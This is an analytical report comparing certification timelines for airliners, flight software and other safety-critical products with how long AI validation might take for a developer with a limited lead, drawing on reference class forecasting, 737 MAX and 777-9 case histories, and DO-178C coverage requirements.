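# What certification times in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices say about how long AI validation would take

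## Why compare AI validation with the certification of aircraft, reactors and medical devices?

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets stated safety requirements. An airliner needs this finding before it carries passengers, a nuclear reactor before it runs, and many medical devices before doctors may use them on patients. It may be called a type certificate, a licence or a clearance, but it always requires evidence, which takes months to gather for some products and more than a decade for others. AI validation similarly means gathering enough evidence that people can trust a given AI system with a given kind of action. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that act on a large scale, so anyone estimating how long validation might take has reason to look at these industries.

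How long validation takes matters most to a developer in a race. Suppose a company is ahead of its rivals and has a system that it could let act on a large scale, for instance by putting it in charge of the research that produces its own successor. Rivals gain ground during every month of checking, and if a less careful one gets there first, the checking may have achieved very little. People planning for this situation assume short leads. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a plan for a responsible company in front, assumes a lead of one to twelve months. The company spends most of it in a pause for safety work and keeps a little for afterwards. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) assumes two to nine months for a company that relies on its own lead, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and ten years only with strong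 international cooperation. Six months of validation would fit within most of these leads and six years only within the longest, though the leads are planning assumptions, not measurements.

A test of an AI system may take only a day, but validation could take months if the test finds faults that are slow to fix. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017, describes a team that has nearly built an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) and then discovers faults that force it to redesign or retrain large parts of the system. In one case, the team wants an alarm that goes off when the system reasons in some forbidden way, but the reasoning is spread over so many components that no alarm can monitor it without a rebuild. In another, the system proves easy to trick, and hardening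 it takes many months. The author, who wants the leading project to be more than a year ahead, compares the work to getting a space probe's code right. The author also warns that the list is narrow, containing the first things that came to mind on one day, so it shows how a team could lose its lead but not how often or how fast that would happen.

### Predicting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of similar past cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps: choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable; work out how the results spread across that class; and place the new project in the spread. The usual example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write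 a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, each member wrote down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and the team's own book took eight.

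The first guesses were based on the outline, the number of chapters and the pace of the two already written. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called prediction from the details of a case the inside view, and prediction from similar cases the outside view. The inside view tends to produce estimates that are too short, because planners can add up the steps they foresee but not the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic delays they don't. An AI team that lists its planned evaluations and allots two weeks to one and a month to the next is taking the inside view.

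One textbook is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's range a fluke. He claims only that the outside view, with a properly chosen class, shows roughly where the answer lies. Flyvbjerg provides stronger evidence that inside views go wrong. He reports that cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 44.7% on average, and that forecasts across all the transport projects with data did not improve in seventy years.

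A "properly chosen" class is difficult to find for an AI forecast. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class becomes harder when there are few clear precedents, as when new and unfamiliar technologies are introduced. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, want at least 20 to 30 past projects to start with, and they allow a forecaster to adjust the estimate if the new project is more or less risky than the class. But they warn that the adjustment may reintroduce optimism unless objective evidence supports it. Someone who looks at a ten-year aircraft programme and estimates one year for AI because it is only software has made this kind of adjustment, which might be right but needs its own evidence.

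A forecast made this way also gives probabilities rather than a single date, which matters to anyone with a fixed lead. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* started from 152 light-rail projects to estimate the delay of a tram extension in Edinburgh. The forecasters dropped the newly built lines, whose delays differed significantly from those of extensions, and kept 89 projects. The allowance for delay was 2 months if the city would accept a 50% chance of an overrun, and 18 months if it would accept only a 20% chance. An AI developer with a year's lead could absorb a delay of 2 months but not one of 18.

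### Yudkowsky's proposition

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compares two projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing power. One builds an aligned advanced AI, meaning one that pursues what its makers intend, and hurries where it can while staying careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. He proposes that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the other, or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, which extra staff cannot shorten by working in parallel.

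If the corner-cutting project takes time *T*, the careful project takes longer by at least *T*/2 or two years, whichever is smaller. The careful project therefore needs at least six extra months if the corner-cutting project takes one year, twelve if it takes two years, and twenty-four if it takes four years or more. To finish first, the careful project needs a head start longer than this extra time. The roadmap's range for the lead is one to twelve months, so if the corner-cutting project takes two years, even the longest lead only equals the minimum extra time.

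The proposition requires only a better than 25% chance of success, so a project could meet it with nearly a three in four chance of failure. No aviation authority would let an airliner fly with those odds. The proposition therefore gives a minimum time for meeting a weak standard. A developer that wanted a 90% or 99% chance of success would presumably need longer, and Yudkowsky gives no figure for that.

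His argument begins with an outside view. On the version of the page at Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, he names six demands and writes that a strong requirement for any one of them ordinarily adds at least half to development time:

- safety of any kind;
- robust behaviour in one-shot situations that nobody can test beforehand;
- robust behaviour under strong forces;
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure;
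- resilience when strong optimisation pushes the system down unusual paths;
- conformity to complicated details of what the user wants.

He adds that a system that has to meet two or more of these would need extraordinary luck to avoid the 50%. He draws an analogy with a space probe, which needs unusual amounts of advance checking because no one can correct it after launch. He also says that a rocket is harder than an aeroplane, with most of its cost going into keeping it from exploding, and that NASA has managed to write almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. His other examples include OpenBSD (an operating system whose developers put security first) and hospital equipment, and he contrasts professional cryptography with an amateur's cipher, surgery on people with surgery on plants, and nuclear power stations with coal-fired ones.

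The list concerns added development time. It gives no dates of application or approval for certification, no durations and no count of projects. Yudkowsky offers the analogies "to the best of my knowledge", and he puts a question mark after the idea that Soviet experience would confirm the nuclear one. He has taken only the first of Flyvbjerg's three steps, proposing a reference class, and the class is very mixed. The analogies are decent support for the direction of the claim, since it's hard to think of an industry where strict safety demands made a project quicker. They are much weaker support for a figure of 50% rather than 20% or 300%.

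Some of the entries don't measure time. A hundredfold cost per line could mean a hundred times as many reviewers working in parallel, which would lengthen the schedule far less. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, separates a development tax in money, computing and researchers' effort from a time-to-deployment tax in calendar days. Its author guesses that the effort of aligning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, came to about 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The work still took about nine months, because collecting examples, training on them, collecting comparisons and evaluating the results had to happen in order. With data and code to reuse, the developers could later do the same in about three months. These figures are dated, and the author doubted that the saving would carry over to models too capable for the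 same techniques, but they show that work with a modest cost can still take most of a year.

Yudkowsky also deliberately leaves out the regulator. For hospital equipment, he counts what safety itself adds and excludes what bureaucracy adds, and for nuclear plants he asks the reader to imagine no regulatory overhead. Much of the extra time he describes goes into building things, such as added modules for monitoring the system, and only part goes into longer tests and slower approval of changes. Certification records can supply the dates that his list lacks, but those dates cover both technical work and official procedure, so anyone using them has to separate the two.

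### Certification terms and the three kinds of time

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared AI with aircraft, nuclear plants and other critical systems that need certification, but he focused on how reliable such systems must be rather than how long it takes to prove it. He notes that industries use different methods depending on how much harm a failure can do. Companies can test self-driving cars in small numbers and confined areas. That approach suits reactors much less, because the damage from one complete failure may not stay local, so the nuclear industry works to estimate and reduce the probability of failure before operation starts. An AI action that is large and hard to undo looks more like the reactor case, which is the main reason this report uses industries whose regulators require evidence in advance.

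Engineers in these industries separate verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that a system built to those requirements does what its users need in real conditions. For automatic braking, verification would establish that the brakes respond to a given radar signal as specified, and validation that this response prevents collisions on actual roads. Lohn points out that in conventional software, the designer decides each response in advance, and reviewers can compare the code with that decision. With an AI system, the designer makes no such explicit decision, and the response is determined during use, after testing is over. Reviewers then have less to verify the system against and must rely more on validation. The term "AI validation" covers both kinds of work here, because both bear on whether anyone has good enough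 grounds to trust the system.

A developer may present those grounds as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a top claim, such as "this system can manage this plant's cooling without a person watching", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches tests or analyses to each. Evidence that the system can manage cooling doesn't show that it can run the turbine.

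Certification records contain three lengths of time, and people often quote one as if it were another. Programme time runs from the application or the launch of a design to its approval. Evidence time is the part of programme time spent producing tests, analyses and trials. Review time runs from when the regulator accepts the application to when it makes a decision.

In an invented example, a firm starts designing a heart pump in month 0 and spends two years on engineering. Bench tests, animal studies and a trial in patients run from month 24 to month 84. The firm then needs three months to assemble its application. The regulator accepts the application in month 87 and approves the pump in month 96.

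| Kind of time | Starts | Ends | Length | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme time | month 0 | month 96 | 96 months | 8 times the lead |
| Evidence time | month 24 | month 84 | 60 months | 5 times the lead |
| Review time | month 87 | month 96 | 9 months | three-quarters of the lead |

The regulator took nine months on the pump, but gathering the evidence took five years. An AI developer with a twelve-month lead who reads only the first figure will conclude that validation fits with three months to spare. All the figures for the pump are accurate, though the longest is almost eleven times the shortest.

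Evidence time is usually the most relevant measure for AI validation. Review time matters where an outside body has to rule before the system may act, and programme time includes design work that even a corner-cutting project would have to do. Evidence time can include some design work too. If the trial reveals a fault in month 50, the months engineers spend redesigning the pump count towards the sixty. Programme time also depends on where the count starts, since it is 96 months from the launch of the pump's design but nine from the accepted application.

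## How long does aircraft type certification take, and what fills the time?

An airliner's type certificate covers one type design, a fixed set of drawings, specifications and software. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. The FAA says certifying a new type can take five to nine years. Manufacturers modifying an existing type can apply for an amended type certificate, which typically takes three to five years. The FAA counts its main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, from application to approval, so these figures are for whole programmes.

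### From application to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases, two of which mostly concern whether the factory can build the aircraft consistently. The process starts with a briefing on the design and a formal application. The FAA assigns a project manager, makes a first assessment of the risks and works out how many staff it will need.

The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules that this design has to meet. If existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA can add special conditions. It can also grant exemptions, or accept an unusual solution if the applicant shows that it is equally safe.

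Next, the applicant writes certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Engineers call these methods the means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, advises applicants to get the agency's agreement on them early. If an applicant runs a long test before getting that agreement, the FAA may not accept the test as evidence.

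Much of the evidence is analysis. Engineers work upwards from each component, asking what its failure would do to the aircraft, and downwards from each dangerous event, asking which combinations of failures could cause it. If two hydraulic circuits each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in that hour is one in ten billion. But if a burst tyre can cut both circuits, the chance is higher, so engineers also search for shared causes such as fire, leaking fluid, bird strikes and maintenance mistakes. Where analysis can't establish what a failure would do, they test it on the ground, in a simulator or in flight.

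Inspectors compare the prototype with the drawings, because a test on an aircraft that differs from the design is poor evidence about the design. The FAA then issues a type inspection authorization, and its own pilots take part in the official test flights.

Reliability and long-range tests come near the end because they need an aircraft close to its final form. The manufacturer flies it much as an airline would, long enough to expose systems that work at first but later fail. A twin-engine airliner also needs tests for extended operations, known as ETOPS, before airlines may fly it on routes far from any airport where it could land in an emergency. Once all the findings are complete, a certification board confirms that the design meets every requirement, and the FAA issues the certificate.

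The FAA's certification service has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to do checks on its behalf. The FAA denies that this lets companies certify themselves, though in 2022 it ordered manufacturers to report any interference with these employees.

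### The five-year limit and the rule for derivatives

In the US, an application to certify a transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, is valid for five years. *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates* gives three years for every other type and allows longer if the applicant shows at the start that the product needs it. If the time runs out, the manufacturer may file a new application, but the design must then meet the rules in force on the new date. The European regulator also allows five years for large aircraft and may extend the period, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. The limit therefore mainly stops a slow programme from relying on outdated safety rules, and manufacturers can still take longer than five years.

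The rules are more lenient for derivatives of existing aircraft. Under section 21.101 of the US regulations, a changed design should in principle meet the latest requirements, but the manufacturer may keep older ones where the change is not significant, where it leaves part of the aircraft unaffected, or where meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The manufacturer can also reuse old evidence. According to the FAA's guidance on system safety, the work for a modification can range from a short statement that the existing safety assessment still applies to an entirely new plan for showing compliance.

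How much a manufacturer can reuse depends on a judgment about how much the aircraft has changed, and the FAA has described the 737 MAX in opposite ways. One FAA web page says the agency issued an amended certificate because the MAX had "major changes" from the previous generation of 737. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* has almost the same passage, with "minor" in place of "major".

### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

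Aviation authorities call a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which in numbers means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or 10⁻⁹. The FAA's guidance traces the figure to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority started from the accident record and divided:

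1. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. It estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore stay below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in ten million.
3. It assumed that a design had no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

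These are all round numbers, and the authority assumed a hundred failure conditions for convenience. It had found it "onerous and somewhat impractical" to add up every hazard on Concorde and check the total, so it set a limit for each one. If it had assumed a thousand failure conditions, the target would be one in ten billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

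If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would accumulate 90 million hours. Over that time, a single failure condition at the target's limit would be expected to happen 0.09 times, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause nine catastrophes. The FAA states that the figure isn't an accident-rate goal, and a design with every system at its limit would have a poor safety record.

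A calculated 10⁻⁹ is also not enough by itself. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and the calculation doesn't satisfy the rule if experience indicates the failure can occur. Less severe failures have looser limits, about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. Nobody can fly enough test hours to observe a one-in-a-billion rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. Software has no comparable rate, so the authorities examine how developers wrote and checked it.

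### Programme times for six airliners

The Boeing 787 took eight years from application to certification, according to Siemens, which sells software for managing certification and has some interest in making the process look slow. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official called the certification of the Bombardier C Series (now the Airbus A220) a six-year project, but didn't say which events marked its start and end.

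Testing of the 737 MAX 7, the smallest MAX, began in 2018, according to Shepardson and Catchpole's *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*. The MAX 10, the largest, made its public debut in 2017 and first flew in June 2021, according to *Po metų vėlavimų*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt. Dexter (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*, that the 777-9 first flew in 2020.

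| Aircraft | Kind of design | Start event | End event | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | new type | application | certification | 8 years |
| Bombardier C Series | new type | not named | not named | 6 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | derivative | application, January 2012 | certification, March 2017 | 5 years 2 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 7 | derivative | start of testing, 2018 | certification, 3 August 2026 | about 8 years |
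| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | derivative | public debut, 2017 | certification, 20 October 2026 | about 9 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | derivative | first flight, June 2021 | certification, 20 October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Boeing 777-9 | derivative | first flight, 2020 | not certified by late November 2026 | more than 6 years so far |

The MAX 10 appears twice because the choice of start event changes its programme time by almost four years. The 777-9's six years are counted from its first flight and leave out the earlier design work, so they aren't comparable with the 787's eight. These are far fewer cases than Flyvbjerg and Budzier wanted for a reference class forecast. The six aircraft also aren't independent, because five come from one manufacturer, and three belong to the same family and went through the same crisis.

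Test flying takes up little of the time. The 787 flew 4,645 hours in its test programme, by Siemens's count. The 777-9 fleet had passed 4,700 hours by May 2026, according to El Cronista's *Boeing is preparing the world's largest twin-engine plane*, and the aircraft was still uncertified six months later. One aircraft flying without a break would log 4,700 hours in 196 days. The 737 MAX 10 made nearly 1,000 test flights totalling just over 2,000 hours (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), which is less than 5% of the time between its first flight and its approval.

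The regulators' labour doesn't explain how long certification takes either. Siemens puts the FAA's work on the 787 at more than 200,000 expert hours, and the Canadian official gave 150,000 hours for the C Series. At 2,000 working hours a year, each total equals about 12 or 13 people working full time for the whole period. These averages hide busy months and leave out the manufacturers' much larger teams. Still, they suggest that most of the time goes on preparing tests and documents, waiting for parts and decisions, and redoing work when something turns out to be wrong.

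### Engineering, regulatory and commercial delay

An aircraft may be late because engineers have to fix a fault, because regulators introduce new rules or examine it more closely, or because manufacturers and airlines make business decisions. Only engineering delays help much in estimating how long it takes to gather evidence. Regulatory delays would matter for AI where an outside body has to approve a system, and commercial delays hardly matter.

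Much of the MAX 7's delay came from engineering work and new regulatory requirements. Boeing once expected approval before the end of 2022. The Points Guy's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 after years of delays* quotes the FAA on "complex technical issues" and lists the changes the agency required, including an engineering delay to redesign the system that keeps ice off the engines. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) also reports that new federal requirements, which followed the two MAX crashes, prolonged the process significantly. Congress had set a 2022 deadline, after which newly approved aircraft would have to meet a new standard for cockpit alerts, but later waived it for the two unfinished MAX models. The updates to flight-control software and crew alerts belong partly to each kind of delay, because the crashes had exposed real faults and the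 regulator then raised its demands.

Investigating a fault takes time even when it proves harmless. In late September 2026 a software glitch appeared in the MAX 10, and the FAA paused certification. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency then decided the glitch wasn't a safety concern and didn't need to be fixed before approval. The aircraft was certified on 20 October, less than a month after the glitch appeared. Some airlines had reportedly said they wouldn't accept aircraft with that version of the software, so deliveries could still be delayed after certification.

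Some commercial delay also comes after certification. Boeing had built about 30 MAX 7s when the FAA approved the model, but Southwest Airlines, the first customer, did not plan to start passenger flights until three to six months after receiving its first one. An article that compares planned and actual dates of entry into service will count those months as if they were part of certification.

Comparisons with a plan also depend on how realistic the plan was. In 2018 Boeing aimed to deliver the MAX 10 in 2020. When the aircraft first flew in 2021, the company aimed for 2023. Both forecasts seem to have left little allowance for a crisis or a redesign, as is common when planners take what Kahneman called the inside view and forecast from the details of their own project rather than from the record of similar ones.

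### The 737 MAX and one software function

The crashes of 2018 and 2019 involved MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights a false reading set it off repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again 20 months later, in November 2020.

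FAA specialists had flight-tested the control system, including MCAS, before they approved the 737 MAX in 2017. Flights with a working sensor could show that MCAS did its job, but the danger came from a false reading combined with a crew trying to make sense of several warnings at once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an unwanted activation, so it classified the failure as less than catastrophic. The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe therefore didn't apply, and neither did the requirement for evidence that might have exposed the mistaken assumption. Congress later instructed the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of how fast pilots respond to them, and the agency's 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

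The repair was small in scope. The new software compares two sensors, activates once for each high-nose event and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. But the grounding lasted almost a third as long as the original certification. Writing code can account for only part of that time, because Boeing and the regulators also had to repeat the safety assessment, look for similar assumptions elsewhere in the aircraft, revise pilot training, fly new tests and satisfy authorities in other countries, partly during a pandemic. The twenty-month grounding is therefore a better guide to how long a regulator may need to trust a system again after an accident has discredited the original evidence than to how long it takes to fix a software function.

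Some of the work continues after certification. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the MAX 10 needed an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor for its approval. Ryan writes that airlines must fit sensor and alerting improvements across the rest of the MAX fleet by October 2029, more than 12 years after the first MAX was certified.

The rework helped more than one model. The MAX 10 shares most of the MAX 7's changes, and the FAA approved it 11 weeks after the MAX 7. A Boeing executive told staff that lessons from the MAX 7 were speeding up work on the MAX 10, and the close approval dates are consistent with that. But the two programmes had run side by side for years, so the 11-week gap doesn't show how long a second variant would take from scratch.

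### The 777-9 and an engine seal

The 777-9's fault appeared before the aircraft had carried any passengers. Its engine, the GE9X, received its own certificate on 28 September 2020, after about 5,000 hours and 8,000 cycles of testing. In February 2026, more than five years later, its manufacturer, GE Aerospace, disclosed a possible problem with the mid-seal, a part that connects the front and rear sections of the engine. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that further tests had shown the seal was less durable than GE expected. According to iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X*, the FAA said on 22 October that it will not certify the aircraft until it has approved the new seal.

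GE moved fairly fast, identifying the cause of the problem by April and shipping engines with a redesigned seal to Boeing by August. It hoped for FAA approval by the end of the year, about ten months after the disclosure. So even with a known cause and a single part to replace, the rework was likely to take most of a year, and GE would spend roughly the last four months waiting for approval of a part already in production.

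Some faults stay hidden for a long time because they appear only after a part has worn. If ten engines run for 500 hours each, engineers have 5,000 hours of test data, but a seal that fails after 2,000 hours will have survived in all ten. Adding more engines would not reveal the fault, because each seal would still have run for only 500 hours. The 2,000 hours are serial time in Yudkowsky's sense, unless engineers find a trustworthy way to age the seal faster.

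The FAA limited the delay by letting some work overlap. Engines with the old seal can still fly in the certification tests, including those for ETOPS. But the FAA wanted a plan for certifying the new seal before it would authorize the ETOPS flights, and CAPA's *GE Aerospace expecting FAA certification for engines with upgraded mid-seal* reports that those flights were on hold for this reason. One part could therefore delay a test of the whole aircraft, even though the test didn't require the new version of that part.

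Boeing's forecasts changed as these dependencies became clear. The company originally planned to bring the 777-9 to market in 2020. Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* reports that in June 2026 Boeing's chief executive expected the testing to have no effect on deliveries. By September he had announced a further delay because of the engine approval, according to the German report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. GE's finance chief said that same month that the seal would not delay entry into service in 2027.

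Lufthansa, the first customer, then learned that its first aircraft would slip from the first quarter of 2027 to the second, and *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026) adds that the new date is not guaranteed. Emirates expects its first jets late in 2027. Its president told reporters he was vague about the numbers because Boeing seemed vague too, according to Khaleej Times' *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year* (2026). In late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay.

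## How is flight software approved when its failure rate cannot be measured?

Hydraulic pumps wear out, so engineers can run many of them and measure how often one fails. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in its code is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger it. No law of physics gives the rate of these failures, and testing can only partly establish it, because even a modest program accepts more combinations of inputs than anyone could try. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide for aviation software engineers, states that the usual statistical methods of quality assurance work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. AI systems are also software and share this difficulty, so flight software is the closest established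 case to AI.

### Fly-by-wire and the need for a software standard

The problem became urgent with fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer reads the pilot's commands and moves the control surfaces. NASA sponsored research on them in the 1970s as a way to save fuel. An aircraft can burn less fuel if its designers let it be aerodynamically unstable, but then it needs a computer to keep it steady and will crash if the computer fails.

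A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes how the FAA set the reliability requirement. The agency first proposed that the controls should be as reliable as the wings, meaning they should never fail, but engineers had no way to design to that requirement. In May 1974 the FAA sent NASA a one-page memo that instead required the loss of every control channel on the same flight to be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per flight hour.

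The first jumbo jets of the early 1970s could already land automatically in zero visibility, using duplicate or triplicate computers so that no single fault would disrupt the landing. But those computers had to work only for the few minutes of approach and landing, whereas fly-by-wire controls have to work for the whole flight.

In the late 1970s two US research organisations, Draper Lab and SRI International, designed competing fly-by-wire computers for NASA. Each computer had spare processors and could detect a faulty one and keep running without it. Researchers injected faults, measured how the computers responded, and used some of the results in mathematical models of reliability. They also wrote proofs of correctness. NASA flew a converted F-8 fighter with digital controls in the 1970s, and Airbus introduced them to airline service with the A320 in the late 1980s, more than ten years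 after the FAA's memo.

Spare processors protect against broken hardware, because two processors rarely break in the same hour, but if they all run the same program, a mistake in the code will affect them all at the same moment. Separate teams can instead write different versions of the program. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that this makes a system more reliable, but they say the improvement is very difficult to quantify, because nobody can assume that the versions will fail independently.

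The authorities therefore needed another way to judge the code. RTCA, a US body that brings companies and regulators together to write standards, published the first version of DO-178 in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, dates from December 2011.

### Levels and objectives

Aviation authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and they judge software by what it does in one of them. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between seemingly separate systems. As a Boeing 747 took off from Johannesburg in 2009, its slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, retracted because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched.

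Software assurance therefore starts from the aircraft's safety assessment. Engineers ask what would happen if a function stopped, went wrong or acted when it shouldn't, and the worst outcome sets the software's level, from A to E. Each level has a number of objectives, which state what the developer must show, for example that the requirements are consistent with one another, without prescribing the method. Some objectives also require independence, which Ansys, a software vendor, defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this testing.

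| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 33 | modified condition/decision |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 21 | decision |
| C | major | 62 | 8 | statement |
| D | minor | 26 | 5 | none |
| E | no effect on safety | 0 | 0 | none |

The previous version, DO-178B, had a similar number of objectives, with 66, 65, 57 and 28 for levels A to D. Of the current 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*.

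*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, works out the unstated argument behind the standard and shows what each level adds to it. At level D, the developer shows that the software's requirements follow from those of the aircraft system, and that the finished program meets them on the computer that will run it. The developer must also identify every version of the requirements, code and tests (configuration control), so that it is clear which version of the program each test result applies to.

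At Level C, the developer must also verify the detailed requirements, the architecture and the source code, which accounts for most of the increase from 26 objectives to 62. Level B adds seven objectives, mostly about whether the requirements and design can be verified and suit the target computer, and requires independence for 13 more objectives than Level C does. Level A adds only two objectives but requires independence for 12 more than Level B.

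The tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one. Two more objectives and 12 more independent checks are supposed to justify trusting software to meet the lower rate, but the standard contains no calculation that connects the objectives to the failure rates.

### A worked example of structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Testers write tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests reached. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's spoilers, the wing panels that help it slow down after landing, when "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the wheels are on the ground, B that the engines are idling, and C that the pilot has pulled a lever. Each can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

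For statement coverage, every instruction must run at least once, and a single test in which the spoilers deploy might be enough. Decision coverage needs two tests, one in which the whole condition is true and one in which it is false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that A, B and C can each change the result while the other two stay fixed. Four tests provide it:

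| Test | A: wheels on ground | B: engines idling | C: lever pulled | Spoilers deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | false | true | true | yes |

- Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A has an effect of its own.
- Tests 1 and 3 differ only in B, and prove the same for B.
- Tests 2 and 4 differ only in C, and prove the same for C.

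If the programmer forgot B and wrote "A or C", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, so a developer who stopped at decision coverage would miss the mistake. Test 3 would catch it, because the spoilers would deploy while the engines were still producing thrust.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. LDRA, another vendor of testing tools, says *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Six conditions need at least 7 tests instead of 64, and twenty need at least 21 instead of more than a million.

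These tests can still miss some mistakes. Suppose the programmer wrote an "exclusive or", so that the spoilers deploy if either "A and B" or C is true, but not if both are. All four tests would pass, and the three pairs would still show that A, B and C each have an effect, so coverage would be complete. But if the aircraft landed normally and the pilot also pulled the lever, the spoilers would stay shut. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, suggest that it may be prudent to test every combination of inputs to an exclusive or.

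MC/DC is also a partial check on the requirements. Rushby points out that tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. If no such test reaches some code, a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and should perhaps be removed. But coverage can't show that a requirement is wrong. All the tests will pass even if nobody wrote down that the spoilers should never deploy based on only one wheel sensor.

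### What assurance costs and how long it takes

Good cost data are scarce, and measured calendar times by level are scarcer. Rushby notes that the companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about their work mainly when a failure leads to an official investigation. Any figure in months for level A is almost certainly an estimate.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said that MC/DC was difficult to achieve, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. These are opinions, many presumably from people who had to do the tests or pay for them. Hayhurst and Veerhusen also cite a case study by Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson, which found that MC/DC was fairly expensive but did not cost significantly more than weaker forms of coverage. The extra tests also found important errors that tests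 based only on the requirements had missed. The study covers a single case, but it examined actual software, so it deserves more weight on cost than the survey. If it is typical, most of the cost comes before the last step to level A.

Moving from level D to level C adds 36 of the 71 objectives, which fits that picture. But the number of objectives is a poor measure of effort, because one objective can take far more work than another. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the industry's methods, mainly code reviews, automated analysis of the code and testing, as "slow and expensive", but don't say how long they take.

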